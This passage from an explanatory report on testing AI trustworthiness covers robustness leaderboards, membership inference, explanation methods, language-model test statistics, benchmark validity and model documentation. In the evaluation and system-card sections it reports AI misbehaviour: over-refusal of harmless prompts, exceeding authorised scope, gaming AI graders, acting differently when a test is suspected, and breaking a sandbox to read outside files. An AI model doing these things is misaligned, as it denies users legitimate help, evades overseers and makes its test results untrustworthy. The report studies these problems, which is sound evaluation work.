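| CIFAR-10 | Total change of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
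| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On the first row, AutoAttack can turn a correct answer into a wrong one for about 18 of every 100 images. The best figure on that test has improved since March 2021, when it was 66.56%, but the newest model Bunzel found dates from 2024. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to anything more recent, though it reliably records what its entrants achieved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small changes largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though it is a "toy" version of the security problem. A model that resists small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated photograph.

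The last column shows how much accuracy robust models lose on ordinary inputs, which robustness papers seldom report. Part of the gap arises because the best ordinary models use different designs. When Bunzel compared models of matching design, the robust ImageNet models were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The matched comparison is less reliable on the CIFAR tests, because many designs had no published ordinary accuracy and Bunzel used the figure for a related design instead. For a company that expects few deliberate attacks, a loss of that size on everyday inputs could outweigh the benefit of robustness.

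Dioptra, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), manages experiments and does not supply a score of its own. According to NIST's *Motivation* page, NIST built it because there are too many possible combinations of attack, defence, model and dataset to track by hand. Users assemble an experiment from modules, and the platform saves a snapshot of everything in it so that others can repeat the test. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* dates the first full release to July 2024, after two years of preliminary versions. NIST's *Dioptra* page, which covers version 1.1.0, lists developers, buyers and auditors as intended users. The saved history may be more useful to an auditor than any single metric because it shows which attacks the tester ran and with what settings.

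### Membership inference

The most common software test of privacy is membership inference, an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, finding out that a person's record was in the data reveals that the person has HIV.

Models often fit their training records more closely than new ones. An attack can therefore score each record, for example by how confident the model is in the correct answer, and label the record a member of the training set if the score exceeds a threshold. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) describes this as a statistical hypothesis test. An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it labels as members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. A threshold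 that only 0.1% of non-members exceed gives a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Average accuracy is a poor summary of these attacks. For example, on equal numbers of members and non-members, a cautious attack might label 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members as members, while an indiscriminate one might label 60% and 40%. The indiscriminate attack is more accurate overall (60% against 52%), but only 60% of the people it labels as members are members, compared with 98% for the cautious attack. The cautious attack does more harm because it exposes some people almost with certainty.

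*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Earlier papers had often reported results equivalent to false positive rates between 3% and 40%. One widely used attack, which relies only on the model's error on each record, identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate has since become the convention. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports an average over the whole range of low false positive rates, because a result at a single threshold can be unstable.

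Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% may be too high when members are rare. If a million candidates include 1,000 members, the cautious attack flags 50 of them and about 1,000 non-members, so fewer than 5% of the people it flags are members.

### From an attack to a privacy bound

The same two rates set a limit on what a developer can claim about differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a training procedure behaves almost the same whether or not any one record is included. Its main parameter is ε, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and for any event that depends on the trained model,

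P(event with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(event without the record) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. Let the event be "the attack says that the record is a member". Its probability is the true positive rate (TPR) when the record is in the data and the false positive rate (FPR) when it is not. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Ignoring δ, a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1% gives ε ≥ ln 50, or about 3.9, so a claim that the procedure has an ε of 1 would be false. The true ε may well be far above 3.9, because a stronger attack could raise this lower bound. Testing with a weak attack can therefore overstate a model's privacy, as it can its robustness.

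This point calculation treats the two measured rates as exact, whereas a statistical audit allows for chance. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the attack flags 50 members and one non-member. The measured rates are 5% and 0.1%, but one false alarm is too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. With joint 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 3.7% and the false positive rate at most 0.56%, which supports an ε of only about 1.9. With 100,000 records in each group and the same measured rates, the supported ε rises to about 3.7.

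The auditor also has to fix the threshold before looking at the test results and decide at random which records go into training. The auditor can do this by training many models or by inserting many marked records into one model. The analysis has to account for any dependence between records that share a model. The sample calculation above assumes they are independent.

Upper bounds on ε come from proofs about the training procedure. Libraries such as Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy add noise during training and calculate an upper bound. If an audit finds a lower bound above the calculated upper bound, the software probably contains a mistake. An audit that finds no such contradiction does not prove that the privacy guarantee holds.

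High attack scores are also weak evidence that a named individual's data was used in training. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can often produce an equivalent model trained without the disputed record, and so plausibly deny using it. This worked for at least 87.8% of records in CIFAR-10, and for 95.7% against the attacks that perform best at low false positive rates. The test is more useful for measuring how much a system leaks than for settling a dispute over one person's data.

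Other privacy tests try to reconstruct the training data. In model inversion, for example, an attacker tries to recover images that resemble those a model learned from. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had been testing defences with fixed attacks, and that attacks with simple changes to suit each defence recovered substantially more information. It also found that models better protected against reconstruction tended to be less robust. Croce and colleagues reported in 2020 that robust models do not always leak more than ordinary ones, so the trade-off may depend on the kind of leak. A developer who adds a defence for one property would be wise to retest the other.

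Membership is also hard to define for language models, because their training data covers much of the internet and the same passage may appear in many places, sometimes with small changes. Rando and colleagues argue that it is therefore unclear what counts as a training record, and that a clean set of non-members hardly exists. If a tester uses recent articles as non-members, an attack may score well by recognising recent topics rather than detecting membership.

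### Credit for each feature

Explanation methods try to show why a model gave a particular output, usually by assigning each input feature a share of the credit. One widely used approach comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are available. With n features in all, the credit for feature i is

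φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output when i arrives.

Suppose a loan model uses two features, income (a) and years in the current job (b). Its output is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with a alone, 0.3 with b alone and 0.9 with both.

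| Order | Change from a | Change from b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| b, then a | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The credits add up to 0.70, the difference between the full output and the output with no features. One feature adds 0.3 on its own and the other adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them.

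SHAP, a popular Python library, computes or approximates Shapley values. Exact calculation requires rapidly more computation as features are added, since 20 features form more than a million sets. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, which is a harder problem. SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other records, and the choice of those records changes the credit each feature receives. If features are related, this can also create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

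LIME, another common library, explains one case by fitting a linear model to the model's outputs for altered versions of the input. Versions closer to the original get more weight, and the linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. If LIME uses the same four outputs, with a weight of 1 for the full input, 0.5 for each input with one feature and 0.1 for the empty one, the coefficients are 0.54 for a and 0.34 for b. With equal weights they would be 0.45 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley values. Both sets of numbers are calculated correctly. They differ because LIME describes the model's behaviour near the input, so its answer depends on how the user defines "near", while Shapley values divide up the whole change in output between the empty input and the full one.

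### Faithfulness and disagreement

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. Testers often check this by deleting features in order of their supposed importance and measuring how the output changes. In the loan example, removing feature a cuts the output from 0.9 to 0.3, while removing feature b cuts it only to 0.5, so the test supports ranking a first. With many features, testers plot the decline and compare it with the decline when features are deleted in random order. They take a steeper early fall as a sign of a better explanation.

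Deletion tests, like the explanation methods they evaluate, can be misled by unusual inputs. A photograph with a grey patch is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the deleted part mattered. The test also needs a rule for replacing what it deletes, and it may favour explanation methods that use the same rule. Some researchers retrain the model without the deleted features to avoid strange inputs, but then they are testing a different model. Faithfulness scores are therefore most useful for ruling out explanations that do no better than chance.

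Without a firm test, disagreement between explanation methods is hard to resolve. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had met such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving them. A lender that must tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal could give a different reason depending on which software library its data scientists used. Kaye and Dixon criticised governance tools for recommending methods that included SHAP and LIME. The disagreement between methods is a good reason for an auditor not to accept a single plot as proof that a model is explainable.

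*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that controls how much weight agreement receives. This could spare users from conflicting explanations. But two methods can share the same error, so their agreement does not establish that the explanations are faithful to the model. A developer who trains for agreement also can no longer treat it as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

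## Test suites for language models and agents

A test suite for a language model is a collection of prompts or tasks with rules for scoring what the model does. Testers use suites to check behaviour that a table of past decisions cannot capture, such as whether a chatbot will help with a crime or reveal private data. Many models now also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or command line, so testers have to examine their actions as well as their words.

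### One test from start to finish

A harness is software that feeds test items to a model, collects its outputs and scores them. One example is *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops with Meridian Labs. It includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and users can build their own.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer-service assistant gives away other customers' personal data. In Inspect, the test would have five steps:

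1. Dataset: the company writes 500 items. Each has an input, such as a message from someone who claims to be a customer's husband and asks for her address, and a target, which describes an acceptable response.
2. Set-up: a component called a solver turns each item into a prompt and adds the company's standing instructions. If the assistant is an agent, the solver also gives it tools, such as a search of a mock customer database. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its mistakes away from real systems.
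3. Sampling: the harness sends the prompt to the model and records the response. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester also decides how much randomness to allow and how often to repeat each item.
4. Scoring: a scorer compares the response with the target and gives it a 1 or a 0.
5. Aggregation: the harness averages the results. If 400 of the 500 responses are acceptable, the score is 80%.

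Inspect also logs each conversation. The log is often more informative than the score, because a reader can see whether the assistant refused to reveal an address or failed to find it.

### Scoring by match, by program and by model

The simplest scoring method checks whether a model's output exactly matches a stored answer, such as "B" or "42". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. The method is repeatable and takes little compute, but it can reject a correct answer because of its format, as when a scorer that accepts only a number rejects "The answer is 42".

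A program can check results that have no single correct wording. In the customer-service test, it could search the agent's messages and tool calls for the customer's address. This search would catch an agent that refuses in its final message after emailing the address, but would miss one that describes the house as "the one opposite the station".

A third option is a model judge, a language model that reads each response and applies written criteria. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4 between pairs of answers with those of human experts. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When the researchers swapped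 the order of the two answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases.

Those results concern an old model and general helpfulness. Agreement is a less useful measure for safety tests, where most responses are acceptable. Suppose people mark 50 of 1,000 responses as unsafe. A model judge catches 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags 20 of the 950 safe ones. It agrees with the people on 96% of responses but misses two-fifths of the unsafe ones. A judge that marked every response safe would reach 95% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.58 for the first judge and zero for the second.

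Such a judge can also understate the difference between models. Here it flags 50 responses, which is the correct total only because its two kinds of error cancel out. For a safer model with a true unsafe rate of 1%, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 2.7% of responses, most of them false alarms. The first model would then appear less than twice as likely to give an unsafe response, when it is actually five times as likely. Testers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of each model's responses to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction.

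Models may also learn to produce responses that an AI grader rates highly but that aren't what the user wanted. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at this. That description is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to have people check some of the highest-scoring responses as well as the failures.

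### How uncertain a score is

The 500 items are a sample of the many requests that the company could have written, so another 500 would give a somewhat different score. If the items are independent, the standard error of a score p on n items is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the company can report 80% ± 3.5 points.

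Suppose a second model scores 83% on the same items. The two intervals overlap widely, but comparing the models item by item gives more information than comparing the intervals. If the second model passes 25 items that the first fails, and the first passes 10 that the second fails, the difference is 15 items, or 3 points. Its standard error, calculated from those 35 disagreements, is about 1.2 points, so the difference is probably real. If the models had disagreed on 135 items with the same net gain of 15, the standard error would be about 2.3 points and the difference could easily be chance.

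Items are often not independent. The company might have written 100 customer stories with five requests about each, and a model that misunderstands a story may fail all five. If the correlation between results within a story is 0.5, the variance is three times as large:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The standard error rises to 3.1 points and the interval widens to about ±6.1, as if the test had only 167 independent items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that accounting for such clusters more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

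Running each item several times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's responses, but not the error that comes from the choice of items. Suppose that five-eighths of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between items and the rest from the model's randomness. Running each of the 500 items ten times would then reduce the standard error from 1.8 to about 1.5 points, and further runs could not reduce it below 1.4. A tester who treated the 5,000 responses as independent would wrongly report a standard error of 0.6 points.

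A score of zero failures also has a margin of error. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but if a test has 300 independent trials and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million tasks.

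These calculations are elementary, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### From HELM to the suites of 2026

Early suites were designed to test more than accuracy. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University built HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*) because developers were testing their models on different tasks and could not compare the results. HELM tested 30 models under the same conditions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used *DecodingTrust* to test the trustworthiness of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests but easier to mislead with malicious instructions, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely.

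*TrustLLM*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), compared 16 models and found that some were too cautious. One small version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 57% of harmless prompts.

Two later suites relate more closely to product decisions. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released AILuminate in December 2024 to grade how often a chatbot gives hazardous responses. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) built *COMPL-AI* to translate the principles of the European Union's AI Act into technical tests. The tests reflect the researchers' interpretation of the law, so a high score does not establish legal compliance.

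| Suite | What it covers | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency | Scores by task, and a ranking by share of rival models beaten |
| DecodingTrust | Eight areas, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and three kinds of robustness | A score for each area |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics | Scores and rankings by task |
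| AILuminate | Twelve hazards, such as help with violent crime | One of five grades, from Poor to Excellent |
| COMPL-AI | Six principles, including transparency, privacy and human oversight | Scores from 0 to 1 |

The same terms can mean different things in different suites. Robustness in DecodingTrust includes resistance to misleading examples in the prompt, whereas AILuminate's main grade concerns hazardous responses to fairly ordinary requests. A company therefore cannot substitute one suite for another just because both are described as measuring safety or trustworthiness.

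Newer tests are narrower and closer to actual use. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in text and speech. GDPx, a test of professional tasks, includes an alignment score. Mowshowitz quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

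Mowshowitz nevertheless calls the model "pretty misaligned". Both judgements could be correct, because an agent can handle personal data carefully and still misread what its user wants. A buyer would learn more from the permission and privacy results than from a single alignment score.

### Turning sub-scores into a grade

Most suites combine many results into a few scores, so someone must decide how much each result counts. The table below shows invented scores for two models, combined in two ways. The second method weights refusing harmful requests at 60% and the other two scores at 20% each.

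| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 95 | 80 |
| Answers harmless requests | 60 | 90 |
| Protects private data | 80 | 75 |
| Total with equal weights | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 85.0 | 81.0 |

Model Y scores higher with equal weights, and model X scores higher with the other weightings. If the second and third scores split the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses when refusals count for more than about 45%. No technical fact determines whether 40% or 50% is correct. A service for children might reasonably favour X, and a hospital whose doctors ask about overdoses might favour Y; each can make that choice if the suite publishes its sub-scores.

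An average can also hide a serious weakness, such as model X's failure to answer 40% of harmless requests. Evaluators could instead grade each model by its lowest sub-score, which would put Y ahead of X by 75 to 60. A strong result then can't make up for a weak one, but the grade depends heavily on the noisiest or hardest test.

HELM's original leaderboard avoided weighting raw scores by using a mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. A model's mean win rate therefore depends on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on one task and B beats A on another, so both have a mean win rate of 50%. A third model is then added and finishes between them on the first task and last on the second. A's mean win rate rises to 75% and B's stays at 50%, although neither model has changed.

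AILuminate grades systems by comparing them with a reference system built from small open-weight models. "Good" means roughly as many unsafe responses as the reference, and "Very Good" means fewer than half as many. The top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1% unsafe responses. The judge's accuracy is critical at that level, because a model that never gave an unsafe response would still miss the top grade if the judge wrongly flagged even 0.2% of its responses.

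### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Many of the concepts these suites measure have no agreed definition. In a review of benchmark papers, Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review required judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. It also covered only papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it may have missed tests that companies developed for their own use.

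If two tests measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Capability benchmarks, such as those for reasoning and knowledge, mostly agreed with one another, but many safety benchmarks did not. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, pairs of benchmarks with the same label often had correlations near zero or negative.

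Similarity between benchmarks sometimes depended more on the scoring method than on the concept tested. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that those using a model judge resembled one another more than they resembled benchmarks of the same concept with other scorers. Similarly, in bias tests, a model's rank on one benchmark's gender questions was closer to its rank on the same benchmark's race questions than to its rank on another benchmark's gender questions.

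One example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that chooses John may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. An improvement on BBQ may therefore show that a model has become better at reading comprehension, with little change in how it treats people. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

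The fairness part of DecodingTrust has a different problem in that it may give worse scores to models that have learned more about real inequality. The model predicts from a description whether a person earns more than $50,000, and its score worsens as the gap in predictions between groups grows. Fairness scores tracked knowledge benchmarks more closely than bias benchmarks, and models with higher knowledge scores tended to do worse on fairness.

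Low agreement does not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because bias in hiring and bias in storytelling may be separate problems. Desai and colleagues say that safety may have many dimensions. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once. But a company that wants to know about one kind of bias should not rely on a general "bias" score. Even tests of the same kind of bias can fail to predict behaviour in longer writing, as *Bias in Language Models* found for gender and occupation.

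Refusal tests performed better. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as one would expect if both kinds of test work. This correlation is also a good reason to report the two results together, because a model can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. The model may then memorize the answers. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that their training data included some of the originals. Similarly, a model trained on the published prompts of a safety test might learn to refuse them but still comply when someone rewords them.

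A benchmark can become contaminated without anyone cheating, because public items spread across the internet and developers who repeatedly choose the best-scoring version of a model will gradually fit it to the test. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items hidden, checking for contamination when the benchmark first appears, and using programs to generate new items.

ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, follows the first recommendation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that the organisers report top scores only on private and semi-private puzzles. AILuminate likewise publishes practice prompts and keeps the official ones hidden. But outsiders cannot inspect hidden items for mistakes or bias. The items can also leak over time, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

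### Dependence on the set-up

A test score depends on both the model and its set-up, including the prompt, tools, memory and time limit. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, is a recent example. It measures reasoning rather than trustworthiness, but set-up affects trustworthiness scores in the same way. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard set-up with 81.2%, so the choice of set-up also affects which model appears best.

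The two harnesses differ mainly in how they handle memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. On the standard harness, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the tester allowed. On the adapted one, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, and its best run cost less.

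OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game with reasoning retained and long conversations condensed. On the official harness, no leading model had completed more than the first level of that game. The objection is reasonable, since a person playing the game does not forget their thinking after every move. ARC Prize replied that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should succeed with it too. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

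There is a case for using either an adapted or a standard harness, but the resulting scores are not directly comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% from the adapted harness with 7.8% from the standard one. Part of that difference came from the software around the models.

Smaller changes to the set-up can also affect rankings. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's on 14 shared benchmarks. HELM showed models a few worked examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues showed none. On four benchmarks that required an exact written label, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. These figures are rough because the two studies had just three models in common.

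The best set-up for a trustworthiness test depends on the test's purpose. A company checking its own product should test the version its customers will use, with the same instructions, tools and filters. A tester measuring how much harm a model could do should give it the best tools available, because a weak set-up would make the model look safer than it is.

### Models that suspect a test

An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. A model might behave better when it knows it is being watched, as people often do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

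The 96% figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96% of cases. Nor does it show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might have the same suspicion when working for a customer. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured that ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by giving models a mixture of test and real transcripts. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

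If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, test results can be very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it does not. If it suspected a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate would be about 1.4%. If it suspected a test in only 20% of real cases, it would misbehave in about 8.2% of them, six times as often. Looking only at the test cases where the model suspected nothing would not help much. A set of 1,000 trials would include about 40 such cases, and even if the model behaved well in all of them, its true rate of misbehaviour without suspicion could be as high as 7%.

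According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic says that the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by using real files and plausible company names, or by continuing conversations from actual use. More capable models may still notice small inconsistencies, so testers would have to keep making the tests more realistic.

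Testers can also try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (its published report on the model) describes suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour became more frequent in some of the tests, which suggests that suspicion had been improving the results. However, the same activity may serve other purposes, so suppressing it could alter behaviour for unrelated reasons. Testers also cannot rely on a model to write down its suspicions, because training it to stop mentioning them could lower the recorded rate while the model continues to recognise tests just as often.

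## Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A test result is useful to other people only if they know which system it describes, what data the testers used and what they left untested. Datasheets, model cards and system cards record this information under more or less standard headings. Developers compile them from their own records, and the documents have an effect only if they lead a reader, or the developer writing them, to make a different decision.

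| | Datasheet | Model card | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A dataset | A trained model | A model together with its safeguards |
| Who writes it | The people who create the dataset | The model's developers | The developer's research and safety staff, with outside testers |
| Main records | Collection plans, consent forms, labelling instructions | Training settings and test results | Test results, reviews of training, logs of early use |
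| When | In stages, from before collection to release | At release, and again for each new version | At release, with later corrections |
| Who might act on it | Developers choosing data | Buyers, and developers building on the model | Business customers, regulators, researchers |

A data card is a lighter version of a datasheet. Google published one with Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs.

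### The questions in a datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups:

- Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what each record represents, what is missing, whether the sample represents a larger population, and whether a reader could identify individuals.
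- Collection: how and when the creators obtained the data, what they paid the workers, and whether the people described gave consent and could withdraw it.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: what others have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it.
- Distribution: who may have it, and under what licence.
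- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

Dataset creators should read every question before they collect any data, then answer each group of questions at the matching stage. Seeing the consent question in advance, for example, lets a team ask for consent instead of only recording after collection that it did not.

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the final version spreads them across the stages. After advice from lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

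### The fields of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections. The right-hand column below contains example entries for each section, based on an invented credit-scoring model.

| Section | What the developer reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, version, type of model | Version 3, based on decision trees |
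| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses out of scope | Personal loans up to €20,000; not mortgages |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age, sex, length of credit history |
| Metrics | Measures and cut-offs, with reasons | Share of reliable borrowers refused at a score of 620 |
| Evaluation data | Source of the test cases | 40,000 loans from 2024 |
| Training data | The same for training, as far as the developer can disclose it | 300,000 loans from 2019 to 2023 |
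| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Refusal rates by age and sex |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Wrongful refusals may push people towards costlier credit |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice | See below |

The breakdown by group is central to the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a smile detector shows that the detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. They also rule out using the detector to judge emotions, and warn that the test photographs had no labels for race or skin type. A second sample card covers two versions of a program that detects toxic comments. The early version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better, so an outdated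 card can badly misdescribe the current product.

### A limitations entry that a buyer can use

Suppose the maker of the credit model writes:

> The model may be biased and may not perform equally well for all populations. Users should exercise caution.

This is true of almost any model, and a bank cannot do anything with it. Compare:

> We tested the model only on people whom an earlier system had approved, so we do not know its error rates for other applicants. Among borrowers who repaid, a cut-off of 620 would have refused 11% of those with at least two years of credit history and 30% of those with shorter histories (300 of 1,000, margin of error about 3 points). We recommend testing the cut-off on your own records first, and having staff review refusals of people with short histories.

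A bank can combine these figures with its own. If a fifth of its reliable applicants have short histories and the error rates carry over, the model will wrongly refuse about 1,480 of every 10,000 reliable applicants, including 600 with short histories. That group would make up 41% of the wrongful refusals, about twice its share of reliable applicants. The bank can then estimate the cost of reviewing such refusals, choose another cut-off or buy a different model. A bank that lends mostly to recent immigrants, who often have short histories, should probably not buy this model.

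### System cards for frontier models

A system card covers a far wider range of behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and each section identifies which of them Anthropic tested. The tests cover seven areas: catastrophic risks under Anthropic's safety policy, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's welfare, and capabilities.

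Much of the card concerns what the model might do on its own or help someone else do. Bias and election integrity together take up about seven pages. The card briefly describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This would leave most of a datasheet's composition questions unanswered. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists the previous versions' parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed.

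The card does include unfavorable findings. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that during external testing it exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A customer could act on some of these findings, for example by restricting which files an agent can access.

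Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside testers contribute, but they are not always fully independent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the successor model, Mythos 5.2, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary for that model's card, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version.

### How completely developers fill in the forms

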